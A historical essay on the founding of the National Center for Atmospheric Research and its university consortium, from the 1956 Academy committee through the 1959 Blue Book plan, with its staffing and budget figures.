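# The founding of NCAR and its university consortium, 1956 to 1965

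## American weather science in the 1950s

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a laboratory for studying weather, climate and the upper atmosphere, opened in Boulder, Colorado, in 1960. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, paid for it. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a nonprofit consortium that universities had set up in 1959, ran it. The center's staff did their own research, and the center also gave university scientists access to aircraft, computers and instruments too expensive for their departments. According to the center's own short history, a small group of scientists, most of them university faculty, designed the center.

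NCAR's founders set out to expand weather science by adding one shared institution to the existing departments. Anyone who wants to build up a research field, as some people in AI safety now do, faces many of the same choices. Before they had any money to fix their field, the founders wrote down in detail what they thought was wrong with it.

### Forecasters and university departments

American meteorology had developed around the daily forecast. The federal Weather Bureau, which collected observations and issued forecasts, dated from 1870. It began in the War Department, then moved to Agriculture in 1890 and to Commerce in 1940, according to the Department of Commerce's *The National Weather Service in the 1940s*.

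In 1956 the National Academy of Sciences appointed a Committee on Meteorology. In its interim report of January 1958, the committee argued with some regret that forecasting and science had drifted apart once the telegraph made forecasting practical, and more so in the United States than in Europe. By the early twentieth century, it wrote, the American meteorologist's work had sunk "almost to the status of a trade." The report survives as an appendix to the University Committee on Atmospheric Research's *Preliminary Plans for a National Institute for Atmospheric Research* (1959), the plan that representatives of fourteen universities drew up for the future center.

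Norwegian scientists explained weather by the movement of large air masses and the fronts between them. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a meteorologist who had studied with them in Bergen, urged the Weather Bureau to adopt their ideas. The Bureau rejected them, as Physics Today's *Inventing Atmospheric Science* recounts, and Rossby founded university departments instead. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began its course in meteorology in 1928, and by 1940 the new approach had started to reach the Bureau too.

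The Second World War turned the few existing meteorology departments into training schools. Military operations across oceans depended on forecasts, and the services sent thousands of young people to learn how to make them. *Why Norman?* (Lewis, 2010) describes one trainee, Walter Saucier, who entered the University of Chicago's program in August 1942. Nine months later he was a junior weather officer in England, where he went on to brief bomber pilots. The services required recruits to have a good background in mathematics and physics but taught them little beyond forecasting. About four in five left meteorology when the war ended.

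Those who stayed had a larger academic field to work in. Lewis counts twelve new departments between the war and the late 1950s, which brought the total to sixteen. The Academy committee counted twenty-two schools, probably because it included universities that taught meteorology as an option within another science. Only seven of the twenty-two offered a doctorate in meteorology. Many departments worked in inconvenient or temporary buildings but still had room for at least 50 percent more students. Few science students thought of applying. They knew the meteorologist as the man who read the forecast on television, and about nine in ten American meteorologists did work for the government, mainly on forecasts.

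### Research on military contracts

The armed services paid for most American weather research. When the University Committee surveyed the seventeen most active universities in 1958, it found that they received about $3.5 million a year for atmospheric research, almost all of it federal. About 90 percent of the federal money came from the Defense Department, chiefly through the Office of Naval Research and an Air Force research center in Cambridge, Massachusetts. NSF and the Weather Bureau supplied most of the rest.

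The military also provided students. At Texas A&M, Saucier built up a meteorology program mostly through his contacts at the Air Force Institute of Technology, which sent officers to universities for degrees. Around 200 Air Force students were studying meteorology at about eleven universities in the late 1950s.

The professors were troubled by the form of military funding, not its source. The Academy committee credited the responsible officers with a broad view of what might one day prove useful, and thought there would have been little basic research in meteorology without military support. But contracts ran for a year or less, while universities had to make commitments to staff and graduate students each spring for the following academic year. A department might hold several small contracts for closely related work, each requiring its own reports, and none left it free to follow an unexpected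 lead. In the fall of 1957 the government imposed spending ceilings, and a substantial number of university meteorology contracts ended. The committee believed that the episode had also put promising students off the field.

These complaints came from people who wanted larger budgets, so they deserve some discount, but the Defense Department's own position gave them weight. When the University Committee asked in July 1958 whether military support would continue, Paul Foote, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that it would for areas of research that contributed to the department's mission. This gave little assurance to meteorologists whose work had no military use. Hallgren (1974), in *The University Corporation and The National Center for Atmospheric Research 1960-1970*, records that some people at a planning meeting in January 1958 feared the military would come to dominate the field.

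### Forecasts by computer

The science was also changing. Physicists had long known the equations that relate the motion of air to its pressure, temperature and density. In principle, a forecaster can start from the measured state of the atmosphere, use the equations to calculate how it will change over a short interval, and repeat the calculation from each new state until the forecast covers the next day. But there was far too much arithmetic to do by hand in time, and the full equations also describe rapid waves that don't affect the weather but can swamp the calculation. Theorists found ways to filter out these waves, and electronic computers took over the arithmetic. According to UCAR's *Postwar pioneers* (2010), researchers ran the first such forecasts on the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, on 5 March 1950, after five years of preparation.

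The historian Kristine Harper, writing half a century later in a passage that UCAR reprints, called the new method the great watershed of twentieth-century meteorology and said it had turned a scientific backwater into a rigorous science within twenty years. In January 1958 the Academy committee spoke only of "modest success," although it thought the field was about to enter a productive era.

The departments immediately needed far more computing time for numerical forecasts, and by 1959 demand had almost exceeded the hours that meteorologists could get on computers they shared with other users. They also needed better measurements, because the forecasts were calculated from the observed state of the air, and observations were sparse over the oceans and in the Southern Hemisphere. Better models would require data on how much heat the air gained and lost, which nobody had measured properly.

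### What it took to study one storm

The difficulty of observation is clearest in a single severe thunderstorm. Ordinary weather stations are too far apart and report too seldom to record what happens inside it, so scientists have to go to the storm. The University Committee set out what they would need to take with them.

Groups of twin-engine planes can measure droplets, temperature and electrical charge in the lower and middle parts of a storm cloud. They cannot reach the top, which may be at 60,000 feet or higher, so the upper part requires a jet. Scientists study turbulence by working backward from how an aircraft responds to rough air. This method works best with a very rigid wing, which means using a fighter. Radar gives a three-dimensional picture of the rain and hail and of the motions that carry them. The measurements must be made at the same time because the storm keeps changing.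 These flights produce tens of thousands of data points an hour, and scientists need a computer to turn them into a description of the storm.

No university department had enough money to run a fleet of research aircraft or rent a large computer. The University Committee estimated that a minimal fleet of nine aircraft would cost nearly $4.4 million a year to run, more than all seventeen universities together received for atmospheric research. A large computer would rent for about $1.1 million a year, more than five times the average university's research income in the field. The committee also objected that even if a university did acquire such equipment, one enormous project would distort its teaching and other research.

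Until then, meteorologists had borrowed what they needed. Horace Byers of the University of Chicago led the Thunderstorm Project of 1946 to 1949, in which Air Force planes flew through storms. The project added a good deal to basic knowledge but, like others of its kind, it was temporary. Year-to-year funding made it hard to attract the best scientists to such projects. Military aircraft were not especially suited to the work, and the services were moving toward bigger and faster planes that would suit it less. Even the largest effort then under way, the National Hurricane Research Project of the Weather Bureau and the Defense Department, was nearly canceled after the 1957 hurricane season.

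The storm makes a better case for a national laboratory than much other atmospheric research would. The Academy committee acknowledged that some work needed "perhaps only pencil and paper." Specialists who modeled the atmosphere with fluids in laboratory tanks told the University Committee that they did not need very large special facilities. University departments could in theory have run small research planes, and the committee blamed unstable funding for their absence. Meteorology's leaders thus tended to describe two different problems together. Some research was too big for any department, while other work needed only steadier money, which the government could have supplied through longer grants to the universities without building anything.

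### The Academy, the Foundation and the contract laboratory

The National Academy of Sciences, one of several national bodies involved in the founding of NCAR, is a private society of eminent scientists with a congressional charter to advise the government. Its influence comes from the standing of its members and the committees it appoints, rather than from a large grant program. In the 1950s its president, Detlev Bronk, could put a report directly before senior officials.

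NSF had money, but it was new. Congress had created it in 1950 to support basic research and science education, mainly through grants and fellowships. The National Science Board, whose members the President appoints, set its policy and had to approve a commitment as large as a new national center. The physicist Alan Waterman managed the agency as its director in these years. NSF had done little for meteorology by 1958. Six of the roughly 900 advanced fellowships it had awarded over six years had gone to meteorologists, and it appointed its first program director for atmospheric sciences only that summer. But its purposes fit what the meteorologists wanted. NSF had a statutory duty to foster scientific education, and it paid for lectures and teaching materials that the American Meteorological Society hoped would draw students into the field (Gibson 2020, *Strengthening Fundamental Science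 in Atmospheric Research*).

The Weather Bureau's chief, Francis Reichelderfer, had studied in Bergen and encouraged the Academy's inquiry. But the Bureau had to issue forecasts every day, which made it less suitable as the home for a large weather laboratory. Scientists and administrators at government laboratories repeatedly told the University Committee that they had to put operational problems first, whatever they might have liked to study.

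Physicists already used another way to organize a laboratory, the contractor-run national laboratory. The government pays for the buildings, equipment and salaries, and an outside organization runs the laboratory under contract. The contractor may be a company, a university or a consortium of universities, as at Brookhaven, the nuclear physics laboratory on Long Island. It appoints the director and employs the staff, who are not civil servants. The funding agency sets the budget and general purpose, and normally leaves the choice of experiments to the laboratory. Scientists get equipment that no single university could buy and some distance from the daily business of a government department, but they also come to depend on the agency that signs the contract.

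In a May 1958 speech, James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, argued that the United States should have separate research institutes with proper ties to universities. He said that particle accelerators had become too expensive for one university to finance or keep for itself, and that other fields, such as meteorology, were going the same way. Germany and the Soviet Union had separate research institutes, but he thought they lacked proper ties to universities.

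### The Geophysical Year and Sputnik

Killian spoke at a good time for such proposals. During the International Geophysical Year, which ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958, scientists from most of the world observed the earth, the oceans and the atmosphere on a common plan. They collected more data on the upper atmosphere than existing groups could analyze. The Soviet Union also used the occasion to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Meteorologists expected satellites to show the whole earth's weather at once, and the Academy committee thought this would make meteorological research at least ten times as complex.

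Politicians were thinking about Soviet science. In November 1957 Vice President Nixon told a meeting of business leaders about a warning from the physicist Edward Teller, a member of the Academy committee. Teller had said that if the Soviet Union learned to control the weather first, the psychological effect would exceed that of any military advance. He claimed only that nobody could rule out such control, not that it was likely. His committee was more careful in print, calling for research on the question but saying that justifying a larger program by weather control alone would be an "inexcusable distortion" of what scientists knew.

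The Academy had appointed its committee in April 1956, a year and a half before Sputnik. Rivalry with the Soviet Union did not start the inquiry, though it probably made officials in Washington more willing to listen. When Sputnik went up in the autumn of 1957, federal spending ceilings were closing down meteorology projects at American universities.

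## The Academy committee and its call for a national institute, 1956 to 1958

The inquiry began in the mid-1950s, when Francis Reichelderfer, chief of the Weather Bureau, suggested to Detlev Bronk that the Academy compare progress in meteorology with progress in related fields. According to Malone's *Reflections on the Human Prospect* (1995), Bronk had lost a valuable boat in a hurricane. He appointed the Committee on Meteorology in April 1956, with the support of Louis Rothschild, the under secretary of commerce responsible for the Bureau.

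Histories of the center, such as UCAR's *A center is born*, give the committee's charge as finding ways to increase "our understanding and control of the atmosphere." Bronk used these words in his statement releasing the committee's report in early 1958. The committee's own preface, which doesn't mention control, describes the task as reviewing the state and needs of meteorological research and outlining a program to speed it up.

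### The members and their debate

Eleven people served on the committee. Lloyd Berkner, a geophysicist who had led the push for the International Geophysical Year, co-chaired it with Carl-Gustaf Rossby. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, had worked together on the first computer forecasts. Horace Byers came from the University of Chicago, and Thomas Malone, who wrote the 1995 memoir, ran a weather research group at the Travelers Insurance Companies in Hartford. The others were Edward Teller, Hugh Dryden of the government's aeronautics agency, Carl Eckart of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, Henry Booker of Cornell and Paul Klopsteg, a physicist at NSF.

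Rossby and von Neumann died in 1957. Of the nine remaining members, only Byers, Charney and Malone were meteorologists. The University Committee on Atmospheric Research thought the six outsiders gave the group a desirable detachment. They were detached from forecasting, but two had ties to the kind of institution the Academy committee later proposed. Berkner was president of Associated Universities, the consortium that managed Brookhaven for the government, and Klopsteg was a senior official of the agency that would have to fund the new institute.

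The committee held six full meetings in 1956 and 1957, at research centers across the country, and spent much of the time questioning working scientists. Its members argued at length over whether a national center would drain support from the universities or strengthen them. At a meeting in Washington in November 1957, Berkner told Charney and Malone to think about the question overnight and come back with an unequivocal recommendation. They debated it half the night in their hotel and recommended the next morning that the committee propose the center.

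Berkner then sent the two of them to consult a dozen universities, where the reaction was generally favorable. They already had a conclusion when they made these visits, although the committee had been talking to university scientists since 1956. Malone led the drafting of the report. In his account, written almost four decades later, he doesn't say which arguments decided the matter that night.

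### What the committee found

The committee's interim report, dated 25 January 1958, estimated spending on university research in meteorology at less than $3 million a year. The committee objected to the short, scattered contracts and to the habit of treating research as a way to fulfill military requirements. It thought research should help the services decide what those requirements were. It expected Air Force support for basic research to weaken just when meteorologists needed it most, because the Air Force had to give most of its attention to the weapons and tactics it already had.

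Meteorologists had also drifted away from other scientists. Their subject includes much of classical physics, so its main problems require several disciplines. Yet even researchers who studied the upper atmosphere by then worked apart from those who studied the weather below it.

The committee then compared meteorologists with other scientists. Nine in ten meteorologists worked for the government, and only 8 percent held a doctorate, the lowest share of any field in the comparison. Geologists were next at 17 percent, and physicists were at 51 percent. Twenty-four percent of meteorologists had no degree, against at most 3 percent in any other field. A third were between 35 and 39 years old, the generation that the services had trained during the war, and far too few younger people were following them.

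These figures came mainly from an NSF survey of 1953 and 1954 and partly reflect who counted as a meteorologist. The Weather Bureau promoted experienced staff without degrees into professional posts, and enlisted men made forecasts for the Air Force and Navy. A field with so many practitioners would have a low share of doctorates even if its research were healthy. The number of new doctorates is better evidence of a shortage of researchers. American universities awarded only about 10 to 15 a year in the atmospheric sciences, according to the National Academies' *The Changing Context for Atmospheric Science*. Meteorologists with doctorates earned as much as physicists with the same degree, and the committee suspected that employers were competing for too few of them.

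### Universities first, the institute second

The first of the committee's six recommendations was to increase support for meteorology at universities immediately by 50 to 100 percent. The money was to go to basic research and come mainly from federal agencies that funded such research, with an assurance that the support would be stable. The committee called this step fundamental.

The committee's second recommendation was to create a National Institute of Atmospheric Research, because it thought stronger departments alone would not attract enough physicists, chemists and mathematicians or provide large enough equipment. The other four recommendations concerned recruiting and training people. They said the American Meteorological Society should expand at least tenfold its efforts to interest students, and the universities should form a joint committee on curricula, recruitment, fellowships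 and textbooks. University meteorologists should also help the Weather Bureau educate its staff and guide good students toward fellowships.

A corporation sponsored by a group of universities would run the institute under a contract with NSF. Other agencies could contribute, but through a single contract that NSF coordinated. The committee wanted the institute to be as near as possible to a university with strong graduate departments in mathematics and the physical sciences. The institute would have a large computer, a squadron of research aircraft, a laboratory for studying the atmosphere with radar and other electromagnetic waves, and another for research on satellites and rockets.

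The committee estimated that the institute would need $50 million in capital over five years and an annual budget of about $15 million by the end of that period. It published no breakdown of either figure. The committee gave the universities first priority, but doubling their research would have cost less than $3 million a year in new money.

### The argument for an institute

The committee never set out its case as a formal argument, but its reasoning can be reduced to four premises and a conclusion:

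1. The United States does far too little basic research on the atmosphere, given the scientific opportunities and the economic value of better forecasts.
2. The largest problems require large equipment and scientists from several disciplines working together.
3. A university department that took on such equipment would unbalance its own teaching and research.
4. A new institute could attract scientists from physics, chemistry and mathematics whom the existing departments do not reach.
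5. A group of universities should therefore run a national institute, with federal money provided through NSF.

There was good evidence that the country was doing too little research. Contracts had ended for lack of funds, and departments had room for more students. The Council of the American Meteorological Society had voted in October 1956 that research was not progressing as fast as new technology allowed. The committee put the value of climate analysis and forecasting at more than a billion dollars a year, and the petroleum industry estimated that modestly better long-range temperature forecasts would be worth $100 million a year. These economic figures are weaker evidence, because nobody could tell how much basic research it would take to produce that improvement. The unused capacity was in the universities, so the evidence supports the first recommendation at least as well as the second.

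The need for large equipment was also well documented, both for studying storms and for computer forecasts. But this shows only that meteorologists needed shared equipment. The government could have met that need without hiring a new research staff, by buying a computer for one university and aircraft for another on condition that both were open to everyone. The committee did not compare its institute with such an arrangement.

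The committee wanted more than equipment because it believed that meteorologists and other scientists needed a common place to work. But its own findings include evidence that universities could bring them together too. MIT had abolished its undergraduate major in meteorology and combined the graduate program with the other earth sciences, with classical physics as the foundation. Chicago had tied its work on clouds and atmospheric chemistry to courses in physics and chemistry. The committee presented both as models for other departments.

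It asserted in half a sentence, without citing a case, that large facilities would overbalance a department. The prediction that an institute would attract scientists from other fields had the least evidence. The committee concluded that there were too few meteorologists for the research it recommended. Until physicists and chemists arrived, an institute would have to hire from the same small group as the universities.

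It was still reasonable to expect that some scientists would come. The committee believed that government careers put many young scientists off meteorology. An institute could offer permanent research posts outside the government, and physicists and chemists could be hired immediately. The committee's findings strongly supported more university funding and shared equipment, but the case for a large new research staff in one place depended much more on the members' judgment.

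### Weather control and the Cold War

The committee had refused to base its case on the hope of controlling the weather, and none of these premises depends on it. It did discuss evidence that experimenters, under special conditions, had slightly increased rainfall from some clouds, cleared cloud from a sizable area, and slowed evaporation from water by covering the surface with a film one molecule thick. Control of large weather systems was much further off and might prove impossible.

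To judge whether weather control worked, scientists would have to know what the weather would have done without interference, and that required better forecasts than anyone could yet make. The committee concluded that this called for the same basic research it wanted for other reasons. It also noted that if small disturbances in the atmosphere tend to grow into large ones, forecasts will fail beyond a certain point. People might then change the weather quite easily by acting on the small disturbances, but they could not call this control unless they knew the consequences beforehand. Malone remembered weather control as a significant but not compelling argument.

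The committee's introduction mentioned the Cold War in only one sentence, which was about winning the respect of other peoples through intellectual achievement. Some of the plan's supporters were more alarmed. Henry Houghton, who headed MIT's meteorology department and soon afterward led the University Committee, shuddered to think what would follow if the Russians discovered a way to control the weather first. But Malone also quotes him as saying it was unthinkable to attempt weather control before scientists could predict its effects.

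It is hard to measure how much these fears influenced funders. The University Committee evidently thought Vice President Nixon's remarks about Soviet weather control would help its case, since it printed them in an appendix to its 1959 plan for NSF. It also printed endorsements from the heads of twelve universities. Two of them, at MIT and Michigan, mentioned weather control, and the University of California's representative mentioned Russia's work on the atmosphere. Most of the others wrote about cooperation and advancing the science. When the President's Science Advisory Committee commended the Academy's proposal in December 1958, it cited tornado and hurricane damage. Its opinion was not independent, since Bronk and Berkner were both members. The published endorsements suggest that weather control and Soviet rivalry added urgency to a case that supporters usually made on other grounds.

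### The New York meeting

When the committee described its proposal to Bronk over dinner, he responded warmly but asked for a formal statement of support from the universities. Berkner gave Malone the job of getting one. Malone was secretary of the American Meteorological Society, which was to meet in New York at the end of January.

On 31 January 1958, the day after the society's meeting ended, Malone chaired a discussion at the Manhattan offices of Berkner's organization, Associated Universities. Hallgren lists 21 people present. Five of them, including Byers and Teller, belonged to the committee whose report the group was discussing. Malone recalled that Teller's "towering reputation and formidable demeanor" had been a great support.

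The meeting approved the institute even though it might at first draw staff away from the universities. That approval carries some weight because several of those present ran the departments that stood to lose people. But the resolution endorsed the whole interim report and called for substantially more university research money in the same sentence as the institute, so it doesn't show how the department heads would have voted on the institute alone. The meeting also asked the Academy to begin organizing the institute immediately, together with the universities.

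Columbus Iselin of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution was the only opponent. In a statement to the meeting, he called it unwise to push ahead with such an institute at that time. Hallgren gives no further reasons and does not list him among those present, so he may have sent the statement in writing. The committee's manpower findings would have given him grounds for delay, though he may not have had them in mind.

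The University Committee later wrote that representatives of eleven institutions had approved the resolution unanimously. Twelve people signed it, eleven for universities and research institutions and one as president of the American Meteorological Society. Joanne Malkus, who worked at Woods Hole, attended, but nobody signed for Woods Hole, so the committee's account is compatible with Iselin's objection.

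Iselin had doubts about the proposal but did not campaign against it. By late March he had told Houghton that physical oceanographers worked on similar problems, and had agreed to raise the proposal with the Academy's Committee on Oceanography. Byers feared that the committee would be hostile, but Houghton attended its meeting on 26 April and found general support. The committee did not, however, follow Houghton's suggestion that it name an oceanographer to join the University Committee.

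On 5 February 1958 Bronk and Berkner presented the interim report at the White House to James Killian, NSF director Alan Waterman, and officials from the Commerce and Defense departments. In his public statement Bronk reversed the committee's order, describing the institute first and calling more support for the universities "a second important recommendation." In July the University Committee asked the Defense and Commerce departments about their future support and reminded them that the Academy's first recommendation had been more money for university research. It added that the universities would hesitate to sponsor a national center if it was likely to reduce support for their existing programs.

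## The universities' plan for the institute, 1958 to 1959

The New York meeting had asked the Academy to organize the institute together with the universities, but the department heads soon took over the planning. On 14 February 1958, on Byers's advice, Henry Houghton invited the chairmen of meteorology departments with active research programs to a meeting. They or their deputies gathered at the University of California, Los Angeles, from 26 to 28 February. Hallgren records that they named themselves the University Committee on Atmospheric Research, made Houghton chairman, and set up working groups on university research, manpower and the institute.

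The universities reserved membership for departments that awarded doctorates in meteorology, plus at least one that studied the physics of the high atmosphere. The Academy committee had counted only seven universities with such doctorates, but the University Committee soon represented fourteen. Either the earlier count was low or the members applied their rule loosely.

### A second opinion

The members agreed at the outset to reach their conclusions independently of the Academy committee. This would be difficult, since eight of the fourteen had signed the New York resolution in favor of an institute a few weeks earlier. Byers sat on both committees, and Malone attended the early meetings on the Academy committee's behalf. The Academy paid the members' travel costs until NSF provided a $52,400 grant through MIT. In June the members called it "striking" that they had reached almost exactly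 the Academy committee's conclusions when only one person belonged to both groups, but the other ties between the groups had made agreement likely.

By the end of the February meeting, the working group on the institute had drafted the main reasons that the committee gave in its later reports, some almost word for word.

In March the members met in Madison, Wisconsin, and debated whether the institute should be a facilities laboratory or a "think tank." In May they took a draft report to Washington and went over it with Paul Klopsteg, who was both NSF's associate director and a member of the Academy committee. The discussion led to suggestions that the report make clear the institute would need some permanent staff, give examples of its research, and be written with the agencies that would read it in mind. It was practical for the universities to shape their request with a senior official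 of the agency that would receive it, but this made the planners even less independent of the funder.

The committee issued its first report in June. It asked for spending on university research to rise immediately by between $1.5 million and $2 million a year, and to reach twice its existing level within three to five years. It wanted contracts to last at least three years, with an annual review that kept them in force two years ahead. It estimated that the country had about 300 meteorologists and atmospheric physicists with doctorates. Doubling the research effort would take another 300, so universities would have to award 50 or 60 doctorates a year instead of about ten.

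### Four reasons for an institute

The June report contained four "compelling reasons" for an institute, and the committee repeated them in its final plan:

1. Research on the fundamental problems of the atmosphere must match their global scale and importance.
2. Work on that scale needs equipment and technical help that individual universities cannot properly provide.
3. The problems are so difficult that the best people from several disciplines must work on them together, in larger numbers than a department can manage.
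4. An institute could preserve the alliance of research and education without unbalancing university programs.

One way to test these reasons is to ask whether larger grants to universities would have met the same needs.

Grants could have met the need for a larger effort, because the additional scientists and money that a global problem may require need not be in one place. The committee accepted this for the International Geophysical Year. It thought that concentrating all analysis of the year's data at the institute would be highly undesirable, but that the institute could help coordinate the work.

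The need for equipment is a much better argument. Grants spread over seventeen universities would not have produced a fleet of large aircraft. A grant to one university might have paid for a fleet that everybody could use, but the committee argued that no single machine would be enough, because aircraft, radar and computers had to work together, as in the study of a storm. It thought the same tools would be less effective and more expensive if they were scattered among separate projects. This supports putting the equipment together, though it doesn't settle whether the site should be an independent institute or a campus.

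Larger grants would have partly met the need to bring disciplines together. The committee compared the institute with a single university department, but a whole university already employs physicists, chemists and mathematicians. For research that traces water through the atmosphere by its isotopes, the committee said the pressing need was to bring together the chemist and the cloud physicist, which a modest joint grant could have paid for. The institute would have a greater advantage in subjects that needed many specialists at once, such as the upper atmosphere. The planners also had a few early signs that it would attract outsiders, including physical science students who had switched to meteorology because of the proposed institute.

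The worry that big projects would unbalance universities depended on the case for large equipment. A fleet of bombers and airliners might unbalance a department, but ordinary grants for more students and longer projects would not, and the universities were asking for such grants themselves. Moving big projects to an institute could cost researchers their contact with students, so the planners wanted visiting professors and graduate students to work there.

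The committee had asked itself why existing university and government laboratories could not do the work. It answered by explaining why one university should not take on any of three problems alone: the link between the upper and lower atmosphere, the physics of clouds, and the circulation of the whole atmosphere. It did not work out what several universities could do together with the same money. For aircraft, the planning staff considered government agencies and arrangements in other countries before settling on the institute, but they published only their conclusion.

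### Seventeen conferences

In July administrators and scientists from the fourteen universities endorsed a corporation to run the institute. The committee then needed a plan detailed enough for NSF to estimate the cost, so it recruited Malone, Roscoe Braham of the University of Chicago and William von Arx of Woods Hole as an almost full-time staff, with Jule Charney helping part-time.

Between September and December 1958 the organizers held seventeen conferences, each on one part of atmospheric research, from ozone and severe storms to statistical methods. The University Committee on Atmospheric Research reported that each lasted two days, although UCAR's *The Blue Book that started it all* (2010) calls them three-day workshops. The organizers asked participants to review their subject, suggest what the institute might do in it, list the equipment and kinds of people required, and give their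 opinion of the idea of an institute, including its disadvantages.

The committee counted more than 150 participants. Its published lists contain about 145 different names, with four to fifteen people at each conference. The participants included the statistician John Tukey, the chemist Harold Urey, and Walter Orr Roberts, the Colorado solar physicist who later became the center's first director. Many came from the Weather Bureau, military laboratories and private companies.

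Most participants wanted an institute, but they disagreed about its form. Most of the atmospheric chemists thought it would be more effective as part of a single university's academic community. Only seven people attended their conference, and four of them, including Urey as chairman, came from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, part of the University of California. The objection may therefore have reflected the outlook of one campus. Still, it challenged a central part of the plan, because a university would have given the institute's staff access to students, colleagues in other sciences and an existing library. The committee reported the chemists' view but, without explaining why it disagreed, specified an institute that would be physically and administratively independent of any single university.

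Other groups limited what they asked for. The specialists in laboratory models of the atmosphere wanted their work in the institute's program, even though universities could provide the tanks and other apparatus. Scientists who studied atmospheric electricity called the thunderstorm their most important problem, but agreed that their instruments were too poor to justify a large field project on its electrical effects alone. They wanted the institute to develop better instruments first.

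### The research program and staff

Houghton sent the finished plan to NSF's director, Alan Waterman, on 17 February 1959. It ran to about 300 pages with its appendices, and people later called it the Blue Book because of its plain blue cover. The planners described their design as a "straw" institute, a model detailed enough to debate and to estimate costs from, and left the actual program to the scientists who would work there.

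They proposed research in four areas:

- Atmospheric motion, from winds that circle the globe to small eddies.
- Energy exchange, meaning how heat enters, leaves and moves through the atmosphere.
- Water in the atmosphere, including how clouds form and why they produce rain.
- Other physical phenomena, such as atmospheric electricity, chemistry, light and sound, and processes in the upper air.

The last group included the question of whether burning fossil fuels was increasing carbon dioxide in the air, which the planners called "still unsolved." A problem in this group could qualify for the institute if it needed either large equipment or collaboration between disciplines, a test that much of atmospheric science would pass.

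The institute would do only basic research. Its scientists could experiment with forecasting or weather control, but neither would be a main objective. If they seeded clouds, for example, they should do it to learn how rain forms, not simply to see whether more rain fell. The planners also ruled out routine weather flights. They strongly urged that the institute not be used to pass federal money to the universities. They gave no reason, but the rule would have kept departments from having to ask an institute that might compete with them for grants.

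The staff would belong to three divisions, for physical, mathematical and chemical research. The planners chose these disciplines to avoid reproducing the half-dozen or so specialties into which meteorologists already divided themselves. Physical research, which included instruments, would have 52 scientists, mathematical research 34 and chemical research 19, with three more in other posts, for a total of 108. About half would have a background in the atmospheric sciences, and about half would be visitors staying from a few months to several years. Another 206 technical and professional employees and 236 support staff would bring the institute to 550 people.

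The planners reached that total partly by looking at other laboratories. They found that most needed about ten people in all for each "innovating scientist," so 50 such scientists implied a staff of roughly 550. They also wanted at least two people, and sometimes as many as five, in each specialty so that nobody lost touch with his own discipline. These rules were sensible for designing a laboratory, but they didn't show that atmospheric science needed one this large. In April 1958 committee members had cut an early estimate from 300 people to 200 because they feared drawing too many people away from the universities. Less than a year later, the plan called for 550.

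The planners argued that the country could supply the institute's 108 scientists, only 25 to 30 of whom would be permanent staff trained in the atmospheric sciences. At the existing rate, universities would produce twice as many PhDs in six years as the institute needed, and these graduates would replace established scientists who moved to the institute. But in June the committee had written that this rate was too low even to replace the people leaving the field. Both statements can be true only if other employers had too few scientists or the number of graduates rose. The planners expected the number to rise, helped by new fellowships and the attraction of the institute itself.

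### The library, computer and building

The planned library was nearly as ambitious as the laboratory. Ole Groos, chief librarian of the Air Force Cambridge Research Center, planned a collection of 300,000 volumes, about 80 percent of them journals and other serials. He wanted to build it in eight years, although he thought a great scientific library normally took three or four generations. The library would need 45 employees, and Groos wanted them to have an enthusiasm "verging on dedicated fanaticism." The older volumes would cost $4 million.

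Forty-four people would work with a large transistorized computer in the class of the IBM 7090. The planners intended to rent time elsewhere for problems too big for this machine until demand justified a larger one. They estimated that radar and other ground-based equipment for probing the atmosphere would cost about $6 million, including $2.5 million for a radar designed for weather research.

The universities had no site, so their architects designed a building that could stand almost anywhere and grow by adding sections in a line. It would have about 371,000 square feet of floor space and cost $14.7 million. The plans included an auditorium with booths for translators, housing for visitors, and small discussion rooms with a blackboard and a coffee pot but generally no telephone.

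### Paying for nine aircraft

The flight facility was the largest facility in the plan. To budget for it, the planners started with the measurements that scientists wanted, matched them to aircraft available in 1958, and estimated the cost of flying each plane 750 hours a year. They added 30 percent to the basic operating costs because they expected the planes to spend perhaps half to two-thirds of their time away from base. The hourly figures below are the annual costs divided by the planned hours.

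| Aircraft | Number | How the institute would get them | Annual running cost | Cost per flying hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light twin-engine (Cessna 310) | 2 | Purchase | $260,000 | about $175 |
| Heavy twin-engine (Convair) | 2 | Purchase | $585,000 | $390 |
| Four-engine DC-6 | 3 | Lease | $2,470,000 | about $1,100 |
| B-57 jet | 2 | Loan from the Air Force | $1,040,000 | about $695 |

The institute would start with the two Cessnas in fiscal year 1961, spending $220,000 to buy and equip them and $130,000 to fly them, a total of $350,000. The next year it would spend $800,000 on two Convairs, another $800,000 on their instruments, and $510,000 on flying, bringing the year's cost to $2.11 million. In 1963 it would put $2.5 million of instruments into the DC-6s and B-57s, raising the year's total to $3.845 million. From 1964 it would operate all nine planes for $4.355 million a year.

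The facility would cost just over $15 million over the whole period, with $4.3 million for purchases and instruments and $10.7 million for operation. A university given research aircraft would still have faced most of the expense. This is the plan's best support for a shared facility with a permanent sponsor, because short grants could buy a plane but could not guarantee the money to fly it three years later. The argument is weaker for small planes. Each Cessna would cost $130,000 a year to run, which a department might have managed if its research money had doubled and become stable.

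### What the whole institute would cost

The University Committee on Atmospheric Research planned six years of spending. Federal fiscal years then began in July, so fiscal 1960 started in July 1959. The operating and capital figures include the flight costs shown in the last column.

| Fiscal year | Total staff | Operating costs | Capital costs | Flight facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 21 | $1,136,000 | $15,000 | none |
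| 1961 | 75 | $2,350,000 | $14,240,000 | $350,000 |
| 1962 | 155 | $3,408,000 | $7,421,000 | $2,110,000 |
| 1963 | 255 | $6,380,000 | $7,927,000 | $3,845,000 |
| 1964 | 435 | $11,472,000 | $2,650,000 | $4,355,000 |
| 1965 | 550 | $13,296,000 | $1,000,000 | $4,355,000 |
| Total | | $38,042,000 | $33,253,000 | $15,015,000 |

The final budget for capital and operating costs was $71.3 million over six years. The planners bound two earlier estimates into the same volume, so accounts of the founding can give quite different totals without being wrong. The Academy committee's estimate of $50 million covered only capital costs, over five years. The University Committee's estimate of $57 million, from June 1958, covered construction and operation over the same six years as the final budget. The committee made it before holding the conferences or hiring architects, and expected it to be right only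 within a factor of about two.

Detailed planning reduced the Academy committee's capital figure by a third but did not change the annual cost much. The committee had suggested about $15 million a year. Under the final plan, the institute's annual spending would reach $14.3 million in 1965, about four times what the seventeen leading universities together had received for atmospheric research in 1958.

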